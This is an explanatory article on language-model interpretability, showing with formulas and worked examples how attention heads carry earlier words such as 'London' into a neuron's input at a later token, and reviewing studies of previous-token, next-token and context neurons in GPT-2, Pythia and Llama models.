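# Why a neuron in a language model can fire because of words far back in the text

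## What is a neuron in a language model, and how is its meaning usually read?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It does this with a very large number of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Much research tries to find out what individual neurons respond to, usually by looking at the words on which a neuron's output is high. This method works when the word itself raises the output, but less well when the cause is a hundred words earlier in the text.

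GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, contains a neuron that fires in British text but not in American text, even at a word as neutral as "the". Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, traced the difference to the surrounding vocabulary. When the current word is "the", earlier words such as "colour", "behaviour", "London" and "BBC" raise the neuron's input, while "color", "behavior", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. This input is the sum that feeds the neuron, one step before its output. To check the method, Gibson took two texts for each neuron of this kind, one that should activate it and one that should not, and inserted "the" at one position after another without changing the other words.

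To see how "London" can affect what happens at "the", one needs to know how a model passes information along a text.

### Tokens, and why a model looks only backwards

A language model reads text as a row of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and its place in the row is its position. A fixed vocabulary determines how the text is split, sometimes in unexpected ways. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that "Harvard" is one token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without the space. "Social security" is two tokens although it names one thing. A common word often has four different tokens, because adding a capital letter or a leading space produces a different token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) mentions this complication for the word "on".

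Developers first train the model on a single task, next-token prediction. Given "The best pet is a", to borrow an example from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the model must give a probability to "dog", to "cat" and to every other token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text then follows by multiplication:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

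Here tᵢ is the token at position i, and the bar means "given". Every factor depends only on tokens to the left of the one it predicts.

During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position of a text in parallel. The correct answer at position 40 is the token at position 41, so if the computation at position 40 had access to position 41, the model could copy the answer instead of learning to predict it. To prevent this, the architecture blocks every path from later positions to earlier ones. If a neuron fires at "the", the cause must therefore be "the" itself or something earlier in the text.

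### The residual stream and the two kinds of layer

At each position the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same from the first layer to the last. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for the position. Each layer then reads the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one round of updating as two additions:

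x_mid = x + (output of the attention layer)

x_new = x_mid + (output of the MLP layer)

Here x is the residual stream at one position. Since layers only ever add, the stream deep inside the model is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. (Each layer also rescales the vector before reading it, a step known as layer normalisation.)

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, apply the same weights at every position, and at each one they have access only to that position's residual stream. They hold about two thirds of a model's parameters and, in the view of Gurnee and colleagues, do most of the feature extraction.

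An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At the position of "the", the query-key part of a head compares the residual stream there with the stream at every position up to and including that one. This comparison gives each position an attention weight, with the weights summing to one, and so determines where the head reads from. The value-output part transforms the vector at each of these positions, which determines what the head copies. The head then adds the weighted average of the transformed vectors to the residual stream at "the", so the vector there now contains information from other words.

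In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Gibson found that some attention heads concentrate on nearby tokens, some have weights that fall off slowly with distance, and some spread their weights almost evenly over the text so far. The British-English neuron draws on six heads whose weights fall off slowly. Together they give it roughly a running average of the preceding words, so a few uses of "colour" and "London" can affect its activation at a much later "the".

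Whether a first-layer neuron can respond to earlier text also depends on the order of attention and the MLP within the layer. GPT-2 runs attention first, so even its first neurons receive a vector that already includes information from other positions. The Pythia models, a family that the research group EleutherAI built for study, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input. As Gurnee and colleagues note, the first MLP layer of a Pythia model therefore depends only on the current token. Its neurons can respond to earlier text only from the second layer on.

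### What a neuron computes

A language model's neurons are the hidden units of its MLP layers. The Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied range from one with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons to one with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. The model computes a value for each neuron at every token position, so a text of 500 tokens gives 500 values for a single neuron.

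In the older, simpler design the computation goes as follows:

pre-activation = w_in · x + b

activation = f(pre-activation)

addition to the residual stream = activation × w_out

The vector x is the (rescaled) residual stream at the position in question. The reading weights w_in are a vector of the same length. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a large number when x points in the direction of w_in. The constant b is a learned offset that many recent models leave out. The nonlinearity f passes large positive sums and keeps negative ones at or near zero. Its output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron fires at a token when its activation there is high. The writing weights w_out are another fixed vector. A neuron can only vary how much of w_out it adds, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,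 Part 2*, think of the neuron as a fixed push on the residual stream that the context switches on.

The neuron computes its activation from the vector x, without referring to any token. It receives no separate record of which part of x came from "the" and which part attention brought from "London".

There is some reason to expect a single neuron to be more meaningful than an arbitrary combination of neurons, because an MLP layer applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain this by imagining an MLP layer without this nonlinearity. Somebody could rotate its hidden units into new mixtures, undo the rotation in the writing weights, and get exactly the same output, so there would be no more reason to study a single unit than a mixture. With the nonlinearity, rotating the units changes what the layer computes. This creates some pressure during training to align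 meaningful properties with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will align.

Most current open models use a gated version of the neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the design, known as SwiGLU, as standard both in ordinary models and in those that send each token through only some of their MLP weights. A gated neuron has two reading vectors in place of one:

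activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

As before, x is the residual stream at one position. The vector g holds the gate weights, and u holds the up weights. SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, SiLU(z) = z × 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the result is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. This means g·x acts roughly as a switch, and when the switch is on, u·x determines the sign of the neuron's activation and much of its size.

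For example, if g·x = 3 and u·x = 2, SiLU(3) is about 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7. If u·x changes to −2, the activation becomes −5.7. If g·x drops to −3 while u·x stays at 2, SiLU(−3) is about −0.14 and the activation is only about −0.3.

A gated neuron can have a strong positive or negative activation, and a negative one adds the writing vector with its sign reversed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found the gate vector g and the up vector u to be nearly at right angles in the models it surveyed, so the two readings pick up largely separate information. Earlier text can affect either reading. A word far back may open the gate while the current token supplies the up reading, or the other way round.

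### Reading a neuron from its strongest examples

Training sets a neuron's weights without anyone choosing what it responds to, so people have to find that out afterwards. The standard procedure is to run the model over a large body of text and record the neuron's activation at every position. Researchers keep the excerpts with the highest activations, perhaps twenty of them, which are called the neuron's maximum-activating examples. They print these with each token coloured by its activation, darker for higher, and look for what the dark tokens have in common. If the dark tokens are all names of months, they label the neuron a month neuron. For a gated neuron, they do this twice, once for the highest activations and once for the most negative.

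Gurnee and colleagues call this inspection the most basic analysis and warn that it can produce illusions. They also use a somewhat more reliable method, which averages the neuron's activation separately for each token in the vocabulary. This method showed that some neurons that had looked like detectors for athletes' names respond more generally to words about a particular sport. Averaging corrects for a small and extreme sample, but it still assigns each activation to the token where it occurred.

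For some years the main complaint about neurons was that their dark tokens often had nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Much of the field therefore gave up on neurons and trained second models, sparse autoencoders, to extract cleaner units from the activations. That judgement is now being revised. In 2023 an OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, now estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. This estimate is based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata notes that the exact share depends on where one draws the line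 between one job and two, but the change is too large for that to explain.

Language models now do much of the work of interpreting neurons, too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents investigate neurons of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture when a neuron fires, but weaker evidence about why, since the second model can pick out the right passage even if the description doesn't identify which words in it made the neuron fire.

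A description of when a neuron fires can also leave out what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the name "John" in two unrelated settings, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron fires does not include the name. For this reason, some researchers also read a neuron by its output, checking which next tokens its writing vector makes more likely. Top-activating passages are still a normal place to start. Shone and Dunlap use them, along with automated descriptions and output readings, to pick neurons that detect harmful text or help an auditor find hidden behaviour in a finetuned model, so a wrong label can have practical consequences.

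In a coloured display, the dark token is the firing token, the one at whose position the activation was measured. Naming the neuron after this token assumes that it is also the trigger token, the one whose change would substantially change the activation. That is often true. The most common type of neuron that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found, mostly in the first two layers, fires approximately if and only if the current token is one particular word or piece of a word. The assumption is riskier deeper in a model, since *Neuron to Graph* (2023) found that neurons in later layers need, on average, much more of the preceding text before they fire at a given token. The display looks the same in either case. For the British-English neuron, it would colour "the" without showing any connection to "London" some way back.

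## How does attention bring an earlier word into a neuron's input?

A neuron's input is a single vector at the token where it fires. Every layer below the neuron adds to that vector, and what an attention head adds is a weighted sum over positions in the text. Multiplying the vector by the neuron's reading weights gives the pre-activation, which can be split into the separate contributions from those layers and positions. We can therefore calculate how much "London" contributed to the pre-activation at a "the" fifty words later.

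### Where a head reads and what it copies

Write t for the position of the firing token and s for any position up to and including t. For each s, the value-output part of a head computes a copied value from the residual stream x_s:

c(s) = W_O W_V x_s

The matrix W_V compresses x_s into a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and W_O expands the result back to the length of the residual stream. A head therefore passes on only a small part of the information in the stream at s. For example, it might copy something like "British place" from "London" but leave out the fact that the word began a sentence.

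The query-key part determines how much weight each position gets. One matrix, W_Q, turns x_t into a query, and another, W_K, turns x_s into a key. The match between them is a dot product, scaled by the length d of the query:

match(t, s) = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s) / √d

a(t, s) = e^match(t, s) / (sum of e^match(t, r) over all positions r ≤ t)

The exponential makes every attention weight a(t, s) positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. The head then adds this vector to the residual stream at t:

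head output at t = sum over s ≤ t of a(t, s) × c(s)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that how much weight a position gets is separable from what is copied from it. Once a position has its weight, its effect depends only on its copied value. If "the" and "because" both give "London" a weight of 0.5, both receive the same vector from it.

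### The pre-activation as a sum over words

Putting the head outputs into the neuron's formula gives four groups of terms:

pre-activation at t =

b

+ w_in · e(t) / σ

+ sum over earlier MLP layers of w_in · m(t) / σ

+ sum over heads h and positions s ≤ t of a_h(t, s) × [w_in · c_h(s) / σ]

Here e(t) is the embedding of the current token (plus its position vector in GPT-2), and m(t) is what an earlier MLP layer added at the same position. The index h ranges over all heads whose output reaches the neuron, and σ is the scale that layer normalisation applies at position t.

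Earlier words enter the neuron's input directly through the last line, where each head contributes one number for each position. That number is the attention weight times the quantity in square brackets, which is the copied value's score for this neuron. The score is positive if the copied value points along the neuron's reading weights and negative if it points against them.

Elhage and colleagues derive this sum for a one-layer model, leaving out biases and normalisation. They compare the result with a neuron in a convolutional network, long used for recognising images, which has a separate set of weights for each relative position, such as "one pixel to the left". A neuron in a language model has a separate set for each attention head, and the head's attention pattern determines which words those weights apply to.

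The formula accounts exactly for the pre-activation on any text the model has processed. It doesn't by itself predict the effect of changing a word, because the change could also alter the attention weights, the earlier MLP outputs and σ.

Before a neuron reads the residual stream, GPT-2 subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned offset. Llama models use a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Researchers fold every step except the division into w_in and b, because the other steps are fixed linear operations or offsets. Most analyses treat the scale σ as a constant, but it is computed separately at each position. Dividing by it scales every term at t by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

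Every term in the sum also affects σ, so σ is not actually fixed. If replacing an earlier word raises σ from 2.0 to 2.5, the current token's contribution drops from 0.2 to 0.16, even though that token hasn't changed.

The resulting error can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured it for a closely related calculation, the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the score of the correct next token. They computed this effect once with the scale held fixed, and once by removing the head's output and letting the scale adjust. Over 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, the average discrepancy was about 49% of the average size of the true effect. They also finetuned a version of the model with a constant in place of σ, which made the discrepancy zero and the predictions only slightly worse.

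That result concerns whole heads and the model's last normalisation step. A single word usually makes up a smaller part of the vector, so changing it should affect the scale less. Gibson found that for first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, σ varies little with the earlier text when the position and the current token stay the same. This makes the simplification reasonable for the British-English neuron.

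### One strong word or many weak ones

An example with invented numbers shows how an earlier word can make a neuron fire. A first-layer neuron has a bias of −1.0. At "the", the current token contributes +0.2 to the neuron's input, and all attention heads but one contribute a combined +0.1. The remaining head puts half its attention on "London", whose copied value scores 4.0, and half on the special token that marks the beginning of the text, whose copied value scores zero. The head therefore contributes 0.5 × 4.0 = +2.0, which brings the total to +1.3, and the neuron fires. If "London" were replaced with "Texas", which scores −3.0, and everything else stayed the same, the head would contribute −1.5, the total would be −2.2, and the neuron would not fire.

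| Term | With "London" | With "Texas" |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Current token "the" | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Other heads | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Head reading the place name | 0.5 × 4.0 = +2.0 | 0.5 × (−3.0) = −1.5 |
| Pre-activation | 1.3 | −2.2 |

The nonlinearity passes on most of the 1.3 and turns −2.2 into almost zero, so the neuron fires at "the" in the first text but not in the second. Without the last head, the sum would be −0.7, too low for the neuron to fire. "The" is the firing token, and "London" is the trigger token.

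The comparison assumes that "Texas" gets the same attention weight as "London" did. In a real model, "Texas" might get a weight of 0.3 or 0.7, and the total would change with it. Holding the weights fixed in this way is a simplification called frozen attention. Elhage and colleagues introduce it as a thought experiment that runs a model twice. The first run records all the attention weights, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In a model with only attention layers, the second run's output is a linear function of the tokens, apart from normalisation.

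The trigger can also be spread over many words. Suppose the head gives each of 100 tokens a weight of 0.01. Thirty of them are British spellings whose copied values each score 5.0, and the other seventy score zero. The head then contributes 30 × 0.01 × 5.0 = 1.5, although no token adds more than 0.05. With the other terms as before, the pre-activation is 0.8 and the neuron fires.

If the American spelling scores zero, changing one "colour" to "color" lowers the pre-activation only to 0.75, and it takes sixteen such changes to bring it to zero. So the text has no trigger token by the usual definition, even though the neuron fires because of its earlier words.

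Because attention weights sum to one, a head of this kind responds to the share of British spellings, not their number. In a text of 200 tokens with 60 British spellings, each at a weight of 0.005, the head again contributes 1.5. If the longer text still has only 30, the head contributes 0.75, and the pre-activation is barely above zero. The six heads behind the British-English neuron work roughly this way.

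### When the neuron has a gate

Gated neurons, the usual kind in current open models, require applying the decomposition twice, once with the gate weights g and once with the up weights u. Every earlier word therefore has one score for the gate and another for the up reading.

Suppose the British words in a text bring the gate reading g·x to 3, and the current token "the" sets the up reading u·x to 2. The activation is then about 5.7. In an American text, the earlier words bring the gate reading to −3, and the activation is about −0.3. If the earlier text instead sets the up reading and "the" makes the gate reading positive, the neuron can add its writing vector in a British text and subtract it in an American one.

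SiLU is slightly negative for small negative inputs, so a nearly closed gate behaves a little differently from a closed one. With an up reading of 2 and a gate reading of −1, the activation is about −0.5, further from zero than with a gate reading of −3. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) found neurons for which it is clearly wrong to treat SiLU as simply cutting off negative values, as many descriptions do.

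They also found that in many neurons the gate and up vectors seem to stand for the same concept despite being almost at right angles, a pattern they call double checking. If both of a neuron's readings depend on the same earlier words, its activation grows faster than the evidence from those words. A gate reading of 3 and an up reading of 2 give an activation of 5.7, but halving both readings reduces it to about 1.2.

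A gated neuron multiplies its two readings, so there is no single correct way to divide its activation between the words behind them. In the text where the context sets the gate at 3 and "the" sets the up reading at 2, setting either reading to zero brings the activation from 5.7 to zero, so either reading could be credited with all of it. Any division therefore depends on a convention. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each reading half of the credit when they trace neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

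### Relay positions

The first-layer heads of GPT-2 read the residual stream before any other layer has changed it. At the position of "London", the stream contains the embedding of "London" and the vector for the position, and nothing else. Information can therefore reach a first-layer neuron only in one hop, directly from the position of the word to the position of the firing token. For a given head, the score of "London" is close to a fixed number, and one could tabulate it for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. (In Pythia models this one-hop case occurs in the second layer.)

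In later layers, the stream at position s also includes information that heads in earlier layers have copied there from other words. For example, in the text "She moved to London. Later the flat", a second-layer head might copy information from "London" to the full stop with an attention weight of 0.5. A fifth-layer head might then copy that information from the full stop to "the" with a weight of 0.6. By this route, "London" would have an effective weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 at "the".

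The full stop is a relay position, holding information that came from "London". The fifth-layer head may give the full stop its highest attention weight, and might give "London" itself none.

For two heads in succession, with weights a₁ in the earlier layer and a₂ in the later one, the effective weight is a sum over all possible relay positions r:

effective weight from s to t = sum over r of a₂(t, r) × a₁(r, s)

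The later position receives the stream at s after the value-output parts of both heads have transformed it, one after the other. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and value-output matrix. They often saw heads that read from the previous token but none that read from two tokens back, and suggest that a pair of one-step heads may do the two-token reading instead.

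Virtual heads quickly outnumber real ones. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A first-layer neuron receives input from 12 heads. A last-layer neuron can receive input through 144 single heads, 9,504 pairs in which one head feeds another in a later layer, and 380,160 chains of three. Each pair or chain can go through many different relay positions.

A model need not make much use of these routes. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They recorded the attention weights, then removed everything that had passed through two heads in succession, which made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models, which they didn't test.

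In an ordinary model, the MLP layers can also change the information at the relay position. A neuron at the full stop might fire because of the information from "London" and add a new vector to the stream, perhaps one that stands for a story set in Britain. If a later head copies that vector to "the", the path from "London" runs through a nonlinearity, and doubling the input no longer doubles the output. Multiplying the weights together is then not enough to calculate the effect of "London" along this path, and one needs either a further approximation or an experiment on the model.

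In deeper layers, the residual stream at a word's position can also contain information from earlier words. In "Jack London", for example, a head may copy information about a writer from "Jack" to the position of "London". A later head that reads this position can then bring "writer" to the token where the neuron fires. An analysis that traces only this last step would attribute the information to "London", although it came from "Jack".

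Some models need relays to carry information over long distances. Mistral models use sliding-window attention, in which a head can read only a limited stretch of recent text. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that even the first token falls out of view once the window has moved past it. A word further back than the window can affect a neuron only if a position in between has picked up its information. Information can travel about twice as far in two attention steps as in one.

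### When earlier text changes where a head reads

An earlier word can also affect a neuron by changing the attention weights on other words, even if none of its own content reaches the neuron. In the first example, "London" and the beginning-of-text token matched the query equally well, so each had a weight of 0.5. If a third word matches equally well, each of the three gets a weight of one third. The contribution of "London" then falls from 2.0 to 1.33, and the pre-activation falls from 1.3 to 0.63, even if the new word's copied value scores zero.

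In the first layer, one word can change the attention on another only by competing with it for weight, because each key depends only on its own token and position, and the query only on the current token and position. In later layers, the queries and keys also contain information that earlier heads have moved. Suppose an earlier word changes the query at "the" and lowers its match with "London" by 2. The weight on "London" drops to 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12, and its contribution drops to about 0.48. The pre-activation is now −0.22, so the neuron doesn't fire, even though "London", its copied value and the current token are unchanged.

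Elhage and colleagues found a clear case of this in the attention heads of their small models that they named induction heads. These heads let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Camden Town" and, much later, "Camden" again. At the second "Camden", the induction head reads from "Town" and copies it, which makes "Town" a likely next word.

The head can find "Town" because a head in the layer before, which reads from the previous token, has already copied "Camden" into the stream at "Town". There "Camden" becomes part of the key, which matches the query from the second "Camden". To check this account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help on such text, but the heads still read from the right positions.

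Suppose a neuron fires at the second "Camden" because the induction head has brought it "Town". If we change the first "Camden" to "Kentish", the head no longer finds a match and reads from the beginning-of-text token instead. The neuron stops firing, although "Town" is still in the text. The first "Camden" was therefore a trigger token, but with frozen attention it would get no credit for the attention on "Town". Crediting such words requires a separate analysis of the query-key part.

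### Why attention weight does not measure influence

A word contributes its attention weight times its score, and the score can be any number, so the word with the highest weight may not be the cause of the neuron's firing, even with a single hop. In the first example, "London" and the beginning-of-text token both have a weight of 0.5, but "London" contributes 2.0 and the beginning-of-text token contributes nothing.

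Language models put a lot of attention weight on the first token of a text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this happens even though the value vectors there are much smaller than those of other tokens. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), this keeps a model from mixing information across positions too much. A head's weights must sum to one, so when there is nothing useful to copy, the weight has to go somewhere harmless. No position comes before the first, so the stream there is also identical in every text that begins with the same token and contains no information about the rest of the text.

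A word with little attention weight can still contribute a lot to the neuron's input. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens with little attention weight can have very large value vectors. A copied value that scores 40 contributes 2.0 with a weight of 0.05, as much as "London" does with a weight of 0.5.

One remedy, which *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed, is to multiply the value vector a head copies by its attention weight and measure the length of the result. This lowers the first token's score, because its vector is short, but it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions each get a high score even though they cancel each other.

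In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) therefore add direction as a third factor. Their measure for a token is its attention weight, times the length of its copied value relative to that of the attention layer's output, times the cosine of the angle between the copied value and the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained only 5.5% of the variance in this measure across all tokens. Leaving out the first token raised the figure to 45%, and weight and direction together explained 83%, compared with 58% for weight and length.

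These percentages show how far attention weight departs from Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measure, but not whether the measure is right. To test it, they ranked tokens in several ways, set the copied values of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and checked how much worse four language models then predicted text. Predictions worsened most when tokens were ranked by their measure and least when tokens were ranked by attention weight alone. They left first tokens and others like them out of this test.

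The first token does have some influence. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank its value vector towards zero in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. The copied values of ordinary tokens tend to point slightly in a common direction, so many small attention weights can add up to an unwanted push. The first token's copied value points slightly the other way and cancels part of that push.

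Even this measure uses the wrong direction for a single neuron. It compares a copied value with the attention layer's total output, but the neuron responds only to the part of the value along its own reading weights, w_in. A copied value can be long, have a large attention weight and align closely with the layer's output, yet add nothing to the neuron's input because it is at right angles to w_in. Two neurons in the same layer at the same "the" receive the same copied value from "London" with the same attention weight, but it can score 4.0 for one and −3.0 for the other.

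## Which neurons have been shown to fire because of earlier text?

Researchers have found neurons that respond to the previous word, to a phrase a few words back, or to the language the whole text is written in. The evidence linking these neurons to earlier text is much stronger for some than for others.

If a neuron fires at "return" in one program but not at a "return" in a similar position in another, the difference must come from the earlier code, since later tokens can't affect the neuron. Comparing activations at the same token in different texts is a correlational method, but it can show that earlier text matters. Two texts usually differ in many ways at once, so finding out which earlier words matter requires changing individual words and running the model again.

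In most interventions in this literature, researchers change the neuron's activation but not the text. They set the activation to zero or to some typical value, which they call ablation, and measure how the model's predictions change. This shows how the neuron affects the predictions, but not what made it fire.

### The word just before

The simplest case is a GPT-2 neuron that fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* identified it by comparing copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, between 1% and 5% of neurons, including this one, had a close counterpart in the other copies that fired on the same inputs. In one copy of GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had such a counterpart.

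To sort such neurons into families, the researchers wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as "contains a digit", and its score is the share of the neuron's variance that the label explains:

variance explained = 1 − [(1 − β) × var(activation | no) + β × var(activation | yes)] / var(activation)

Here β is the share of tokens with the label "yes". If a neuron's activation were always 3 after a comma and always 0 elsewhere, both variances in the brackets would be 0 and the score would be 1. If commas made no difference, the score would be 0. After finding the comma neuron, the researchers ran the tests again, this time giving each token the label of the token before it. They found many more previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 24, counting from zero.

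Almost any word can follow a comma, so the tokens on which the comma neuron fires would look random. For the same reason, the current token carries little information about whether a comma came before it, so attention must have brought that information. The study didn't change any text or trace which heads were involved, but the correlation would be hard to explain another way. It doesn't rule out that the neuron responds to something that nearly always goes with a comma, such as the start of a new clause.

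Other neurons respond to the combination of the current and previous tokens. Gurnee and colleagues looked in the Pythia models for neurons that fire on a compound such as "prime factors" or "social security", but not when either word is paired with a different one. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated word pairs. One neuron in Pythia 70M responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe".

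No single neuron of this type is a reliable sign of its compound. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons in the same layer, and the sum separated the compound from nearly everything else. All three neurons respond to "social security", but each also responds to different unrelated phrases, so unrelated text rarely activates all three at once.

### Neurons that prepare the next word

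A language model choosing between "a" and "an" has to take account of a word it hasn't written yet. In 2023, two researchers at a hackathon investigated how GPT-2 Large does this. They found a prompt about picking an apple that ended in "picked", after which the model gave " an" (with its leading space) a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model gave " a" a higher probability than " an".

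They then copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, a technique called patching, and checked how much of the preference for " an" came back. They measured this preference as a difference in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. Copying the activation of a single neuron, number 892 in layer 31, restored 50% of the difference. Copying the whole layer, including that neuron, restored 49%, so on balance the layer's other neurons didn't help.

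Patching could have had this effect only if the neuron's activation differed between the two runs. The runs differed only in the fruit, so its name was a trigger token, and the neuron's response to it helped the model predict the word after "picked". Patching the attention layers suggested that information about the apple reaches "picked" at layer 26.

This evidence is unusually direct, but it covers only one prompt. The evidence that the neuron plays the same role elsewhere is correlational. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, the more strongly the neuron fired, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's writing vector also has a far larger dot product with the embedding of " an" than with the embeddings of most other tokens.

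Many neurons in the last layers are linked to a particular upcoming word in this way. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, call them next-token neurons and ask which attention heads make them fire. They give each neuron a congruence score:

congruence = the largest value of w_out · e(v) over all tokens v in the vocabulary

As before, w_out is the neuron's writing vector and e(v) is the embedding of token v. A neuron with a high score pushes the model strongly towards one token. Researchers took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and ran 10,000 prompts to find the 20 that activated each neuron most.

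They then shortened these prompts by cutting words from the beginning as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. One prompt for a neuron that predicts "go" shrank from a full news article to "while baseball stadiums can come and". The neuron fires at "and", an ordinary word, and most of its activation depends on the few words that remain. The most likely trigger is "come", though nobody replaced it to check.

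To find the heads responsible, Neo and colleagues took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's reading weights:

head score = (output of the head at the firing token) · w_in

The score is one head's contribution to the neuron's pre-activation, summed over all the positions the head reads, apart from the normalisation scale. It therefore identifies the head but not the words that the head read. A head counted as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

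Different attention heads can drive the same neuron in different phrases. For a neuron that predicts "as", one head strongly raises the activation after "as early" and "as high", but not after "such" or "so long". For a neuron that predicts "number", one head raises the activation in phrases about ranking, such as "debuted at number one", and another does so in phrases such as "passport number". Listing the tokens on which the neuron fires, or even the word it predicts, would not show this difference.

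Neo and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the difference between prompts on which a head was active and prompts on which it wasn't. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only this description to predict which of ten new prompts the head would be active on. The explanation score is the average of the share of its "active" answers that were right and the share of its "inactive" answers that were right. The mean score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, only slightly better than the score of about 0.5 expected from random guessing, though some heads scored much higher.

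Some of the failures came from heads that were active only when a phrase from earlier in the prompt was being repeated, much like the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found. Because each prompt repeated a different phrase, the prompts had no phrase in common, and GPT-4 described them vaguely as having a more complex context.

As a final check, Neo and colleagues removed individual attention heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant in three sizes of GPT-2, with p-values from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²³, but the drop was small compared with the original probability. The researchers suggest other heads may perform the same function or compensate when one is removed.

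This experiment shows that the heads matter for the prediction, but it doesn't isolate the neuron's part in it. Removing a head affects every later component that reads from the residual stream, and the researchers measured the probability of the next token, not the neuron's activation. The evidence linking the head to the neuron is the dot product, which gives the head's direct contribution exactly.

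### Neurons that follow the language or the subject

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to study properties of a whole text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. A sparse probe uses only a few neurons. If it uses just one, it is a threshold that classifies a text as French, for example, when the neuron's activation is above a certain value. The team trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models to predict the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files and the origin of documents.

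They judged a probe by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "French" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of French texts that the probe catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means no errors of either type. For these probes, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the whole text. An average can't distinguish a neuron that fires throughout French text from one that fires only on French nouns, so they also recorded the activations at every token. They found single neurons that fire on French text in general, on code written in Go, or on US patent documents.

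The Go neuron in Pythia 1B is the clearest example of a context neuron. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but this neuron fires at it only in Go code. The token is the same in each language, so the difference has to come from the earlier code. Go differs from other languages in its keywords, punctuation and layout, and nobody tested which of these the neuron depends on.

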